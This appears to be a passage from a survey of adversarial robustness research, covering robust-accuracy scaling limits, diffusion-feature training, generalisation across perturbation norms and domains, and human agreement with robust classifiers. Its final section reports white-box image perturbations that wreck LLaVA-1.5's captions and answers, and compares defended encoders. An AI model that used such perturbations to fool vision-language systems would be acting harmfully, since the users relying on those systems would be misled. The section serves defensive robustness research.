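In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how far training against perturbations could raise robust accuracy. They fitted curves relating robust accuracy to network size and to the number and quality of training images. Their best network reached about 74%. The curves levelled off at about 90%, and getting near that level would have taken an impractical amount of computation.

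They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some attacks had changed the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. Benchmarks assume that the budget is too small to change the true label, but at 8/255 this is apparently not always true. A robust accuracy of 100% may therefore be the wrong target for CIFAR-10. The record is still about 15 points below the human estimate.

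### Learning from a diffusion model's features

Huang and colleagues asked whether a diffusion model's internal representations, as well as the images it generates, could help a classifier. The model has to represent what a picture shows in order to remove noise from it.

During adversarial training, the classifier receives an altered image. The researchers give a frozen diffusion model the unaltered version with a little noise added. A small extra network translates the classifier's internal response into the diffusion model's format, and training lowers

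adversarial training loss − 1.2 × similarity of the two responses.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the responses, so it is highest when they point in the same direction. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model, so it needs no extra computation to classify images.

| Network and benchmark | Clean / robust accuracy with generated images | With the diffusion model's features as well |
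|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2, CIFAR-10 | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 74.40% / 54.34% | 76.30% / 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 74.67% / 54.88% | 76.86% / 55.53% |

The gains were small, but clean and robust accuracy rose together in every case. To test whether seeing noisy images was enough, the researchers replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images. With one million generated images, robust accuracy was 62.62% using this network's features, 64.09% using the diffusion model's, and 63.35% to 63.96% using neither. Learning to reconstruct images therefore seems to improve robustness in a way that learning to label them does not, as the results for generative classifiers also suggested.

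### Perturbations that training left out

These gains may not count as strong generalisation. Ordinary training never shows a network adversarially altered photographs, so resisting them is a success on unfamiliar input. Adversarial training adds such photographs to the training data, so resisting the same kind of attack on new photographs is closer to weak generalisation over a wider distribution. A better test of strong generalisation uses kinds of changes that the network did not see in training.

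The networks in the next table learned to resist changes measured by different norms. Besides l2 and l-infinity, the norms include l1, which adds up the sizes of all changes to the pixel values, and l0, which counts the changed pixels. Scionis and colleagues attacked each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Norm used in training | Accuracy under l1 attack, 12 | Under l2 attack, 0.5 | Under l-infinity attack, 8/255 |
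|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| l2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| l1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| l0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The networks in the top two rows come from the same research group and share a ResNet-18 design, so comparing them is fairest. Both resist l2 and l-infinity attacks to some extent, although each was trained on only one of them. An l1 attack can move 12 pixel values across their whole range, but l-infinity training never changed any value by more than 8 brightness steps, so the network trained that way has almost no protection against a few large changes.

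Even within one norm, a network's ranking can change with the size of the perturbation budget, so a network that leads at the benchmark's budget may not lead at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places.

Some robustness also carries over to changes not made by an attacker. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks, especially those trained against l2 changes, tended to be more accurate than ordinary ones on the noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. But for many l-infinity-trained networks, low confidence was a less reliable sign that a picture belonged to none of the network's classes than it was for ordinary networks.

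### Robustness in a new domain

Robustness could also disappear when the test images came from a new source. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several domains and tested them on one they had left out. For example, the domains in the PACS dataset are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and those in TerraIncognita are camera-trap pictures from different sites. The attack in this table is AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget of 2/255.

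| Dataset | Familiar domains, clean / robust accuracy | New domain, clean / robust accuracy | New domain, clean accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% / 76.0% | 75.3% / 56.7% | 80.2% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% / 52.3% | 52.2% / 34.0% | 58.9% |
| VLCS | 79.7% / 58.8% | 69.2% / 47.1% | 74.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% / 52.9% | 27.5% / 4.0% | 44.1% |

Robust accuracy fell partly because the networks also made more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy corrects for this by giving the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. On PACS, the share is 82% in the familiar domains and 75% in the new one. OfficeHome and VLCS show similarly small declines. On TerraIncognita, it drops from 74% to 14%, so a small perturbation made the network misclassify most of the few animals it still recognised at a new site.

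For three of the four datasets, resistance to perturbations largely carried over to new domains. But on every dataset, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from the new domain, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that visual similarity between the old and new domains poorly predicted how much robustness carried over.

### Images built to divide robust classifiers

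Researchers can also test strong generalisation by looking for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree and asking people which classifier is right. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with four leading ImageNet networks trained against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Two were convolutional networks and two transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches.

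To make each picture, they chose two of the networks and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They used BigGAN, a trained image generator, and searched through its inputs for a picture that one network would confidently call a lion and the other a race car. If f and g are the probabilities that the networks give to their assigned classes, the search minimised

−log f(lion) − log g(race car).

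This is close to zero only when both probabilities are close to 1. The search tried 22 candidate inputs per round for up to 500 rounds and used no gradients, so hiding a network's gradient could not defeat it.

Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. The researchers ran the search eight times for each of these 336 combinations. They kept only pictures for which each network gave its assigned class a higher probability than the other class, and ranked these by the smaller of the two networks' probabilities for their assigned classes. The top three from each combination made up the final set of 1,008. A few combinations needed extra runs to produce three suitable pictures.

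Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. Each network's choices matched individual human answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, where chance is 50%. The majority answer among the other people who saw the picture matched those same individual answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not simply guessing. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

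The four networks' scores must average 50% whatever people answer, because the two networks in a pair always choose different classes and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. The test can therefore show only whether some networks match people better than others, and no network stood out. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues showed that a network with human-like category boundaries would have scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the same test, lowering the other networks' scores.

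The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench. These matched people's answers 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on average. This milder result is a better guide to the general difference between robust networks and people, because none of the 17 networks had been used to create or select the pictures. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people noticeably better, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

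None of this contradicts the networks' robust accuracy. Adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and most of the space of possible pictures lies farther away. The test also used pictures chosen because robust networks disagree about them, so it does not measure how often those networks disagree with people about ordinary photographs. It did not include ordinary networks for comparison. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people mostly agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified a picture differently. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network's categories closer to people's but still leave large differences between them.

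### Multimodal models and their image encoders

Many vision-language models receive each picture through a separately trained image network, the encoder. If a small perturbation changes the encoder's output, the language model works from a false description of the picture. Malik, Naseer and Khan measured this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), using LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins CLIP's encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 with different encoders and used full knowledge of each version to design perturbations against it.

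The strongest attack had an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption resembles ones written by people and can exceed 100. The question scores are accuracies averaged over four benchmarks.

| Image encoder | Caption score, unaltered / attacked | Question accuracy, unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 0% |
| CLIP with later adversarial training (FARE) | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 14.2% |
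| Adversarially trained ImageNet classifier | 54.3 / 7.3 | 36.6% / 10.1% |
| Adversarially trained from the start on web images and text | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 25.9% |

With the ordinary encoder, the model lost almost all its ability to describe the pictures. FARE makes the finished CLIP encoder more robust while keeping its outputs close to the originals, so that an existing language model can still use them. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. The encoder in the last row did not have to meet it, and its language model was trained afterwards to work with the new outputs. The resulting model kept nearly all of the ordinary model's performance on unaltered pictures and roughly half under attack.

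Training data also seems to matter a great deal. The ImageNet classifier was also trained adversarially, but without captions and on far fewer pictures. It did worse than the encoder in the last row, even on unaltered images. The two models differ in size as well as data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the captions.

These scores show that robustness in a model of LLaVA-1.5's design has to come from the image encoder. With ordinary CLIP left unchanged, adversarial training of the other parts of the model lowered the caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and left accuracy under the strongest attack at zero. The same training on top of the robust encoder raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. When the training also changed the robust encoder, the caption score under attack dropped to 35.1. LLaVA-1.5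 dates from 2023, and the attacker needs access to the model's weights, so these scores do not show how easily someone could fool the strongest models of 2026.
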